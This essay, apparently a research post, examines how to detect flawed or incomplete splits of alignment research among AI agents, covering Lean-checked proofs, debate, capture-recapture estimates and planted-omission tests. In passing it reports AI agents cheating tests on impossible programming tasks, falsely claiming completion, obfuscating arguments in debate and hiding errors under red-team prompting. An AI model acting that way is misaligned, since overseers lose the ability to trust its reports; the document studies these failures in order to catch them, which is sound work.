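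Some conceptual advances can be tested, however. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in this sense. Some flawed framings also make testable predictions. Michelson and Morley could test the aether because it was supposed to affect measurements of light. The persona selection model might predict how a model behaves after a certain kind of training, and agents could run that experiment many times. They would have much more trouble testing an assumption about systems that do not exist yet, or about behaviour that appears only when a system could do serious harm.

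Carlsmith also thinks that agents that are good at normal science could help with the conceptual part by running many experiments on methods for checking research. Other industries need such methods too, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them. The first goal would be research that matches the work of the best human experts, which is easier to evaluate than research far beyond their level. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, because a method that works on research people can check might fail on research they can't check, and nobody could measure that failure directly.

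People judge a result partly by where it came from. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Bob gives a police investigator a detailed and consistent alibi, which is good evidence if he could not have invented it but almost worthless if he is a superintelligence. Reviewers can often assume that a human colleague is trying to do good research and makes familiar kinds of mistakes. They may not have the same reasons to trust an agent whose training has rewarded it for sounding right, even if it isn't scheming.

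Several of the premises about reviewers are untested. Bowkis and colleagues have evidence that agents misbehave on hard tasks. In their example of impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. To show that errors are harder to catch in AI research than in human research, somebody would have to give reviewers both kinds of research, with known errors in each, and compare how many they miss.

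*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed part of such an experiment, in which AI safety researchers would unknowingly receive faulty outputs from a model. If they missed simple flaws, they would probably miss complex ones too. Its author has since concluded that the design mostly does not work in its current form and is not seriously pursuing it. Even a successful version would test only whether people notice faulty results, and a flawed split can produce results that have no faults.

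### Sooner may still be too late

Nor has anyone measured how long agents and people take to find the same flaw in a split. Even if agents are faster, the flaw could still be hidden when the next system is deployed. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to discover a flaw and agents would need one. If people working alone would have deployed the next system after twelve years, they would have found the flaw in time. If agents speed up the whole programme so that the developer deploys after six months, the flaw will still be undiscovered at deployment.

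Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting their mistakes later, as physicists could when they held a wrong theory of light that endangered no one. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistaken assessment might be a misaligned system already in use. Carlsmith similarly argues that a failed training run wastes time and money but can be repeated, whereas a developer might not get a second attempt after a flawed safety case. He therefore thinks it is important to hold back the development of more capable systems even if agents take over alignment research, because the agents would still need time to find what they had missed.

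## Can proof or debate show that the parts add up to the whole?

In mathematics, programs called proof assistants can check how a problem has been split into subtasks before anyone has solved them. One of these, Lean, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how mathematicians use such programs to break a problem into small chunks, solve them bit by bit and reassemble them with confidence in every piece.

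### Checking a plan that still has gaps

Suppose a planner wants to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. The planner states two smaller theorems, called lemmas, and leaves both proofs blank:

- Lemma A: 2 divides n³ − n.
- Lemma B: 3 divides n³ − n.

In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a blank proof, and the computer treats the statement as true for the time being. The planner then proves the main theorem from the two lemmas. If m stands for n³ − n, Lemma A gives m = 2a for some whole number a, and Lemma B gives m = 3b. Therefore:

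m = 3m − 2m = 3(2a) − 2(3b) = 6(a − b)

Lean checks this line and warns that the theorem still depends on unproved statements. The check shows that the split is sound, so the planner can give each lemma to a different solver.

If the planner forgets Lemma B, there is no b, and the last step fails. Lean displays what is known at that point (m = 2a) and what remains to be proved (6 divides m). Lemma A is not enough to prove this, because 4 is even but not divisible by 6. The solver of Lemma A could not have noticed the problem, since that lemma is true and has the same proof whether or not the plan includes Lemma B. Finding the flaw requires comparing all the lemmas with the goal, which Lean does automatically.

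A false lemma is different because a solver can detect it without knowing the plan. Suppose the planner types 9 instead of 3 in Lemma B. The main theorem still follows, because 3 divides anything that 9 divides, so Lean accepts the plan. But a solver who tries n = 2 gets 8 − 2 = 6, which 9 does not divide. This proves that the lemma is false, and the solver can report it.

Neither the computer nor a solver will catch a theorem that does not mean what the planner intended. Suppose the planner writes the goal as "n³ − n divided by 6 is a whole number" and uses Lean's division for whole numbers, which discards the remainder. Lean then evaluates 7 divided by 6 as 1, so the statement would be true of any whole number in place of n³ − n. Solvers can fill every gap, and the finished proof still won't show that n³ − n is divisible by 6. Only someone who knows what the planner meant can see the mistake.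 *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of statements with accepted proofs were faithful to the intended mathematics.

Lean also doesn't measure whether a split is useful. A planner could write a single lemma identical to the main theorem, and Lean would accept the plan even though it makes no progress. A plan could also pass every check and have parts that are harder than the whole, as Turner argues may be true of outer and inner alignment.

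Some AI systems write such plans themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) to divide theorems into subgoals. According to Chen, Lu and colleagues, the DeepSeek-Prover series reached 88.9% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language. That score depends on the quality of both the plans and the proofs, but researchers can use a proof assistant to measure each separately, by counting how many plans it accepts before the lemmas are proved and how many lemmas solvers then prove. A system can also discard a rejected plan immediately and write another. If each plan has an independent 30% chance of being sound, at least one of ten will be sound 97% of the time.

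### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days.

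According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can post a plan that relies on unproved statements, and each of these becomes a task that another agent can take on without reading the rest. The final proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

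The only mathematics people wrote for this project was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents divided the work themselves, but they followed a published version of Wiles's argument. The project therefore shows that agents can divide a known proof into very small parts, but not that they can find the top-level split of an unsolved problem.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, but that these checks sometimes failed. On the last day, a reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, another lemma that had passed review turned out to be false. Its reviewer had made a mistake a little like concluding that two angles are equal because doubling them gives the same direction,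 when 10° and 190° double to 20° and 380°, which are the same direction. Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of these lemmas, so the mistakes could waste time but could not produce a false theorem.

Agents on Prove2Me can also submit a proof that somebody else's lemma is false. In an earlier project, one agent built a plan on a lemma that lacked a condition for a boundary case, and a second agent disproved the lemma. The first agent added the condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

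Checking each proof only against the statements it directly relies on, as the platform did, is not quite enough. If the proof of theorem A relies on B and the proof of B relies on A, both pass, but neither theorem has been established. The team therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the agents' plan for this recheck included looking for circular dependencies. The next day the team compiled everything as a single project, which would have failed if any gap remained.

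Anthropic also ran a separately written checker, in case Lean itself had a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one such bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof of the same theorem appear in Lean as checked.

A third tool confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one, stated in the standard terms of Mathlib, Lean's main library. If the agents choose a bad intermediate definition, it might make a lemma useless, but it can't change the meaning of a final theorem that doesn't use it. People therefore have to read only the goal and the definitions it rests on. Chen, Lu and colleagues make this easier with an agent that translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original text, so that a person can compare the translation with the original.

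In a project of this kind, any unsound split, at any level, will fail the final check. The remaining danger is that someone has stated the top-level goal incorrectly.

Isolation led to duplicated work. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This waste was tolerable, and it did not affect whether the proof was correct.

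### A proof that nothing is missing

The classification of finite simple groups is closer to the problem of omissions, because it is a theorem that a list is complete. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. They are the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 families of Lie type and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Much of the difficulty is proving that there are no others.

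About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. They announced it as complete in 1983, but one part was missing until a 1,221-page work supplied it in 2004. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete computer-checked version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. As in the Fermat project, people made the top-level split. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, gave the agents an initial blueprint and followed the original proof. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

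The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses. A dropped hypothesis can leave a gap between two parts of a proof even when both authors worked carefully. For example, if one mathematician proves a lemma for odd numbers and another uses it for all numbers, the lemma is true but the argument that relies on it is incomplete.

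Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in showing that the list is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof of this step relied on a false assertion. According to Huxiu, one counterexample is the group PSL₂(49). The theorem and the classification are both true, but Axiom had to take another route, which required proving a new result.

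This lemma was false, so in principle anyone who examined it could have refuted it, but it stayed in the published proof for 40 years. Much of Lean's value probably comes from requiring someone to prove every statement, including those that experts had accepted.

Mathematicians can prove that the list of finite simple groups is complete because the definition of a finite simple group determines exactly what would count as a missing item. Nobody has a comparable definition of "a way in which an AI system could cause harm", so a safety team can prove that its subtasks cover every harm on a list, but not that the list is complete.

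Lean could still help outside pure mathematics by forcing planners to write their assumptions down. It can list every axiom, or unproved principle, on which a theorem depends, and for the Fermat proof it lists three standard ones. For an engineering plan, the list would also include each domain assumption. Nobody could have formally proved that Mars Polar Lander's engines would stop only on the ground without adding an assumption such as "two consecutive contact readings below 40 metres mean that the lander has touched down, and the software ignores earlier ones." A software engineer could then have checked whether the code did ignore earlier readings. But Lean will accept a false assumption entered as an axiom, along with every conclusion that follows from it.

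### Letting two AI systems argue

Debate is a proposed method for answering questions that nobody can state formally. Two AI systems defend opposite positions, and a human judge decides one narrow point on which they disagree. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Beth Barnes compared debate with delegation, using the choice of a travel destination as an example. With delegation, you would give parts of the question to copies of a model. In a debate, two models would each propose a destination and criticise the other's.

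*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version is running, without understanding the rest of the program.

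A judge can rely on a single point because if a claim is false but follows from its subclaims, at least one subclaim must be false. The opponent picks that one, and the other debater has to defend it with further subclaims, at least one of which is again false. With ten subclaims per claim and three levels, the judge examines only one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom. The opponent can also object that the claim doesn't follow from its subclaims, so a debate can expose a bad split as well as a false part.

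Debaters are better placed than solvers of isolated subtasks because each debater can see the whole argument and wins by exposing a flaw in it. If one part of a program writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first, a debater who has both parts can compare them and point out the mismatch. Debate can therefore expose flaws that one participant knows about and flaws that appear only when someone combines facts from different parts. Experiments with language models as debaters and judges have found some gains in accuracy on standard question sets, but these gains don't measure how often a debater exposes an incomplete plan.

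### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate requires an honest opponent to find a false subclaim at every level. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution and thought it might also be an important limit on iterated amplification.

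For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime and supports this with four subclaims: it has no factor from 2 to 3, none from 4 to 5, none from 6 to 7, and none from 8 to 9. (Any number below 100 that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and 9.) The opponent quickly finds the factor 7 and disputes the third subclaim. But if the number is a 1,000-digit product of two large primes, the dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into a million ranges, and the opponent has no practical way to find the range that contains one.

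The opponent can still know that the claim is false. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, although this calculation doesn't produce a factor. A computer can quickly run a similar test on a 1,000-digit number. The opponent then knows that one of the million subclaims is false, but a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. If the guess is wrong, the dishonest debater gets to defend a true subclaim.

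If the judge always sided with an opponent who insists that there is an error somewhere, honest debaters would lose too. For example, one might use the same million ranges to argue, correctly, that some other number is prime.

The split in this example is logically sound, since the number is prime if all the subclaims are true. But it replaces one easy question with a million hard ones, which hides a false subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

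In an earlier version of debate, the debaters avoid the problem by writing out the complete argument in a form a person could judge. For the computer program, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection to every piece of code. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for even an AI system to produce, although a version that another AI system could judge might be short.

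### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the short path through the argument without requiring the opponent to find the error. Their debate has two unequal roles:

1. The prover divides a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high, or that it is too low.
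4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

The prover must now find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw. A simplified bet shows why this helps. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. Calling one of these probabilities too low is like paying 90 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the subclaim is true. A prover who picks at random gains 10 cents nine times out of ten and loses 90 cents the other time, so the average gain is zero. Calling a probability too high also gains nothing on average.

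The ten estimates also do not support the main claim, which needs all ten subclaims to be true. If each has a 10% chance of being false, the expected number of false subclaims is one, so the estimates are consistent with the argument being certain to contain an error. The estimator has blocked the argument without finding that error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who has a suitable argument can win against any dishonest estimator, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, even if the prover obfuscates. They construct this estimator by having a fixed prover repeatedly play against itself, so the second guarantee concerns what an estimator could learn to do against a given prover and doesn't promise the right result in every debate. Their main results cover yes-or-no questions whose correct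 answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that somebody could check with the help of human judgement.

A suitable argument must be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, each with a 1% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all 100, its chance of failing could be as high as 100%, depending on how the errors are linked. If any 60 are enough, it fails only when at least 41 are false. The expected number of false subclaims is one, so the chance of this is at most 1/41, or 2.4%, however the errors are linked. Doubling every subclaim's chance of being false raises this limit only to 4.9%. For the computer program, a stable argument might be a large set of tests that together make a serious fault unlikely, even though no single test is convincing.

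An honest prover who can find only unstable arguments will lose, even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable, and rejecting both is safer. The prover needs only one stable argument to win, and training should reward it for finding one.

This requirement excludes many long chains of reasoning that a proof assistant handles easily. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof were only 99.99% certain, and the errors were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 5%. Mathematicians can rely on such a chain because Lean checks every step. Human judgements about an AI system are much less certain than 99.99%, so an argument built from them needs much more room for error.

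The theory is still developing. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one subclaim is given others. The corrected version uses the separate probability of each subclaim. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

### Why an omission is harder to dispute

Prover-estimator debate can defeat some arguments whose errors nobody can locate, but the debaters still need some reason to doubt the subclaims. In the mathematical model, the debate starts from a fixed plan for reaching an answer that uses human judgement on particular questions. The theorems concern whether the debate gives the answer this plan would give. They do not show that the plan includes the right questions.

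Suppose two AI systems, a prover and an estimator, had debated the plan of the company that tested only single copies of its system before deploying thousands. The test results were accurate, so an honest prover could have successfully defended each one. The estimator would have had no false statement to challenge, because the plan contained no statement about how the copies behave together.

A false statement is easier to dispute than an omission because the opponent can point to it and the judge can examine it. To dispute an omission, a debater has to think of what is missing and show that it matters, and the rules have to allow the objection. The rules in Ought's experiment with film reviews did not allow it.

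A designer could make omissions easier to dispute by requiring the prover to add a subclaim that nothing else affects the decision. The estimator could then give this subclaim a low probability, and one good counterexample would defeat it. But if neither debater has thought of groups of copies, both may consider the subclaim very likely and leave it undisputed. Two debaters trained from the same model will probably overlook many of the same things.

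The estimator could protect against unknown omissions by always giving the extra subclaim a low probability, but this would block sound plans along with flawed ones. A reasonable probability would depend on how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete, which the debaters can't work out from the argument alone. They also can't settle by argument how thousands of copies will behave together if nobody has run them.

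## Which tests can find a flawed split when nothing can be proved?

If a team cannot prove that its plan is complete, the simplest way to test it is to have someone else plan the same work without seeing the first plan.

### Comparing independent splits

Suppose two teams are asked whether to deploy a new AI system, and each lists everything it would need to check. The first team lists 12 considerations and the second lists 10, with six in common. That leaves ten considerations that one team listed and the other left out.

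The overlap also gives an estimate of what both teams missed. The method comes from counting animals, as *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* explains. Biologists catch, mark and release some deer. If many of the deer they catch later have marks, the population is probably small. Software engineers have used this method since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Each inspector's list of faults counts as one catch, and a fault that two inspectors find counts as a recapture.

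In the example, the second team found six of the first team's 12 considerations, or half. If it also found half of all the considerations there are, its list of 10 is half the total:

N = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different considerations, so if the estimate is right, four more are on neither list. We can't tell from the estimate what those four are, but it is a good reason to ask a third team before assigning any work.

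The calculation assumes that a consideration on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Teams built on the same model break this assumption because they tend to list the same considerations, and one that the model never produces can't affect the estimate. Suppose there are 20 considerations, and the teams again list 12 and 10, but with nine in common. The estimate falls to 120 ÷ 9, or 13.3. Together the teams have found 13, so they seem to have missed almost nothing, but they have missed seven.

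The estimate can also be too high. A team of security engineers and a team of psychologists might have only two considerations in common, which would give an estimate of 60. Somebody also has to decide which entries match. "Copies may coordinate" and "users may spread a request over several copies" could count as one consideration or two, and a single extra match would lower the estimate from 20 to 17.

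In studies of software inspection, capture-recapture estimates were mostly too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* found that estimates for real requirements documents were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. A planner can use the estimate in the same way and keep looking when it is high. A low estimate is a poor reason to stop, especially if all the teams use the same model.

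Comparing plans takes much less time than carrying out the whole project under several splits, because the plans only have to be written. But some flaws will appear only when the teams do the work and reach conflicting answers. If both teams receive the same badly stated goal, comparing either their plans or their answers is unlikely to expose the problem.

### Giving one solver the whole problem

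Another test is to give one solver the undivided problem and compare its answer with the team's. In the earlier example of finding the second-smallest number, a solver that reads the whole list will answer 5. Investigating why the team's answer differs will show that 5 never reached the manager.

The investigator should look for a fact that the single solver used but no subtask report contains. If the team changes its answer when given that fact, the split probably lost the fact. This test can reveal information that no subtask covers, interactions between parts, and assumptions that a lead agent added when it wrote the instructions.

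A disagreement between the team and the single solver doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose the team gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time and the single solver gets it wrong 40% of the time, independently. In 100 trials they will disagree about 44 times, and the single solver will be wrong in about 32 of those. Both will be wrong about eight times, so the test will miss about eight of the team's 20 errors. It will probably miss more if the team and the single solver use the same model.

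The single solver is also least reliable on the large problems that most need dividing. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that a single agent gets worse as text accumulates, while teams are more likely to deadlock on tasks where each step depends on the one before. If the single agent and the team disagree on a long task, the reason may therefore be that the single agent made a mistake, not that the split was flawed.

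Comparing the split with a single agent doing the whole task can help, using a smaller version of the problem. A safety team could ask about five copies of a system instead of thousands, and give one agent every log from all five. This takes little more than one extra run and the time to investigate disagreements, but it will miss any flaw that appears only at full scale.

### Removing a part on purpose

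Teams also need to know whether the people and agents who check a plan would notice a missing part. An experimenter can measure this by taking a completed research project, deleting a part known to be necessary, and rewriting the plan so that it reads normally. Solvers receive their individual instructions, while lead agents and reviewers receive the goal and the altered plan. A comparison group receives the intact plan. If reviewers say that something is missing from 60% of the altered plans and 55% of the intact ones, they tend to suspect a gap whether or not a part has been deleted.

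The August study of alignment failures would be a good test case. An experimenter could take the plan for its joint runs, delete the rule against making the model refuse many more harmless requests, and see who asks about helpfulness. The consequence of the omission is already known, because the highest-scoring method on the smaller model broke that rule. However, a model trained on the published study might reproduce the rule from memory, so the experimenter would need a project that finished after that model's training cutoff.

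Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that could include this test. In one, agents continue a completed project from its logs, and researchers compare them with people. In another, non-experts and agents try to reproduce results that are too recent for the model to know, using different team structures and review methods. In a third, a red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team tries to catch them. Planting omissions would extend this last experiment from faulty papers to incomplete plans.

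Some later work comes close to these proposals. *ARE-bench* (2026) starts agents in the middle of real research sessions, including the unfinished files and failed attempts, and scores their next action against a checklist. The paper leaves room for model results to be added later. The benchmark tests whether an agent can continue a project, not whether it notices that the project lacks a part.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, planted flaws in experiment plans taken from published machine-learning papers, typically changing about 2% of the text with each edit. They showed models the original and the altered plan and asked which was sounder. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound plan in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Real reviewers rarely have a sound version to compare with the flawed one. When Opus 5 scored each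 plan separately on a sample of 1,000 pairs, it gave the sound plan the higher score in only 68.8% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models often identified the relevant issue and then excused it. In one case, a model criticised a plan for leaving certain failures out of a success rate, but praised the same choice when shown the plans in the other order. Models also favoured flawed plans that were more detailed or followed common practice. Two models tested on harder pairs did better when told that one of the plans contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind. Asking reviewers to find a defect, instead of asking for a general opinion, may therefore help.

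Human validation suggested that about 86% of the pairs were valid, so a few of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. Each flaw changed a single experiment, and a missing experiment could be harder to notice.

### Why omissions need a different kind of review

Language models have had trouble finding omissions even in very simple tasks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed lines from poems and code changes, and numbers from sequences. Given both versions, models still failed to list many of the missing items. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average, but a reviewer must know where a gap is to mark it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do much better when they have the original to compare.

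A list is harder to check when there is no original to compare it with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reviewing answer keys detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Most of the models were small and answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning removed most of the difficulty when a simple rule, such as "words with a double letter", determined what belonged on the list, but no such rule exists for an alignment research plan.

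Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a possible remedy by giving AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note with one known error. The judges scored the correct version of the note higher than the flawed one 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Neither different wording nor voting made the judges reliable at detecting omissions.

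Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Another detected 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. A reviewer of a research plan can list what the goal requires before reading the plan, and then check the plan for each item. But the reviewer has no transcript to take the list from and has to think of the items. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may be better at finding omissions than the models were.

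Planting an omission is harder than it sounds. In the medical study, only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed verification. The others often failed because the note stated the fact somewhere else. Research plans also repeat information. Experimenters also have to avoid giving the answer away. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers settled the list of planted flaws and the judging rules before any run. They also discovered in time that error messages revealed the code that added the flaws, and removed this clue. A shortened plan could contain similar clues, such as a gap in the numbering.

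Planted omissions can also help a team estimate how many genuine ones remain. Suppose an experimenter removes ten necessary parts from a draft, and reviewers find six of them along with nine genuine omissions. If they found both kinds at the same rate, the draft had about 15 genuine omissions, and about six are still hidden. This is the deer calculation, with the planted omissions as the marked animals. The estimate will probably be too low, because the experimenter could only remove things that somebody had already thought of, and those are easier to notice when missing.

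### Tracing wrong answers back to the split

If a team knows that an answer is wrong, it can look for the step where the mistake began. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought did this with language models. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on questions with known answers, and marks the results. The developer then inspects each step's inputs and outputs in the failed runs, changes the step that failed, and runs everything again.

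They used the method to answer questions about scientific papers, mostly reports of medical trials. The table shows accuracy on papers set aside for testing.

| Task | First split | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
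| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The first split had two steps. A small model chose the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and a larger model answered from that paragraph alone. In the task about keeping to the treatment, 80% of the errors were claims that the paper did not mention the subject when it did. In all 51 of these cases, the chosen paragraph did not mention it. The larger model had therefore answered correctly from what it was given, and it could not detect that the answer was elsewhere in the paper.

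To measure the effect of poor selection, the researchers supplied the correct paragraphs themselves. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so poor selection accounted for 24 points, and the answering step still failed on the remaining 23%. Some of the selection loss was ordinary subtask error, because the small model ranked paragraphs badly. But some came from the split itself, which passed on only one paragraph even when the necessary information was spread across several. The final version passed on more paragraphs, ranked them with a better model and added worked examples for the answering step.

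Tracing can also show that part of a split is useless. For the placebo question, the new split involved examining the groups in each trial and working out what every paragraph implied. Nearly all the improvement came from the paragraph analysis. A simple keyword search scored 94% on this question, although it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

A developer using this method needs known answers to choose which runs to inspect and to tell whether a change helped. Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer, but nobody has one for whether a new AI system is scheming. Tracing a failure is also harder when a lead agent divides the work as it goes. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that somebody has to reconstruct the whole chain of reasoning after the failure to distinguish a bad split from bad work or a bad handover.

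A safety team could still apply its plan to an older system whose faults were discovered later. If the plan would have approved that system, the team can trace why. This would expose omissions that make the plan miss known faults, but the repaired plan may still miss new kinds of fault.

### Letting solvers object

Solvers can help find flaws while they work if they see the original problem and have a way to object to their instructions. They need the original because lead agents sometimes change a task when they pass it on. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), lead agents rewrote requests about books for search agents, and often added details such as the author or the type of publication. These details were less reliable for books published after the model's training data ended. A search agent that sees only the rewritten request may look for the wrong book, but it could notice the difference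 if it also had the user's words.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, built a system in which a worker can pause at any point and ask the lead agent to change its task, tools, background information or budget. The worker has to describe its progress, say what should change and supply evidence. Across three benchmarks, the system's success rate was on average 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest alternative. On one benchmark, in which circumstances change during the task, the system succeeded 55.5% of the time with one of the models, compared with 44.5% for a single agent.

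In a separate test, the researchers removed workers' access to tools without warning. The system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. But a worker can easily tell that a tool has stopped working. Each worker received its own subgoal and selected background information, and the experiments did not test whether workers would notice a missing subtask or a false domain assumption. To test that, researchers could plant omissions in the lead agent's plan and compare workers who see the original problem with workers who don't.

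Lead agents can also revise a plan without waiting for an objection. In *TDAG* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a lead agent rewrote later subtasks using the results of earlier ones. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) reports that replanning during the work raised success on a set of web tasks by 10.31 points, to 53.94%. Similarly, the simulated firms that did best divided the work first and reunited later. In both cases, new information can change how the parts fit together.

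Revising a plan can introduce omissions as well as remove them. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans with human ones before and after the agents had explored a website. The agents completed more of their subgoals after replanning, but when they wrote plans in a formal planning language, the share of missing steps also rose, from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of those steps may have been unnecessary. But a plan can also become easier to complete because it omits a difficult step, so a higher completion rate does not show that the new split is better.

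A lead agent also has to know when to act on an objection. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents that failed to produce acceptable research could not judge when to use substantial feedback and had trouble abandoning failing approaches. False objections also do harm. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own work detected the most errors but did not improve the final answers. A cheaper reviewer from a different model family produced the largest gain. The study suggests choosing reviewers whose objections are usually right over those that object most often.

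*AION* (2026) describes a system in which workers may ask whether the lead agent posed the wrong question, and agents doing routine work cannot dismiss a reviewer's objection. These rules take time to follow, and they can't help if neither the workers nor the reviewers have reason to doubt the plan.

### Which test to run first

A team about to ask AI agents whether a new system is safe to deploy should first compare independent splits. The comparison takes a few hours, and an omission is easiest to repair before work starts. At least one list should come from people, and the others from models whose past errors differ. The team should investigate everything that appears on only one list, whatever the estimated total.

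It should then try the combined plan on an older system with known faults and trace any failure back to the step that caused it. This takes longer, but it is the only one of these tests that checks the plan against a known answer.

Planted omissions come next, because the team needs to know how reliable its reviewers' approval is before depending on it. The test takes a lot of work to prepare, but the team can reuse the altered plans on other projects if the reviewers haven't seen them. If reviewers miss most of the planted gaps, the team should not treat their approval as evidence that the real plan is complete.

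Once work begins, every agent should have the original question and a person or agent it can raise objections with. The undivided run can happen at the same time, on a version of the problem small enough for one agent to handle. Its answer should stay hidden from the team until both have finished, so that neither influences the other. The team should resolve any disagreement between the two answers before anyone decides to deploy.
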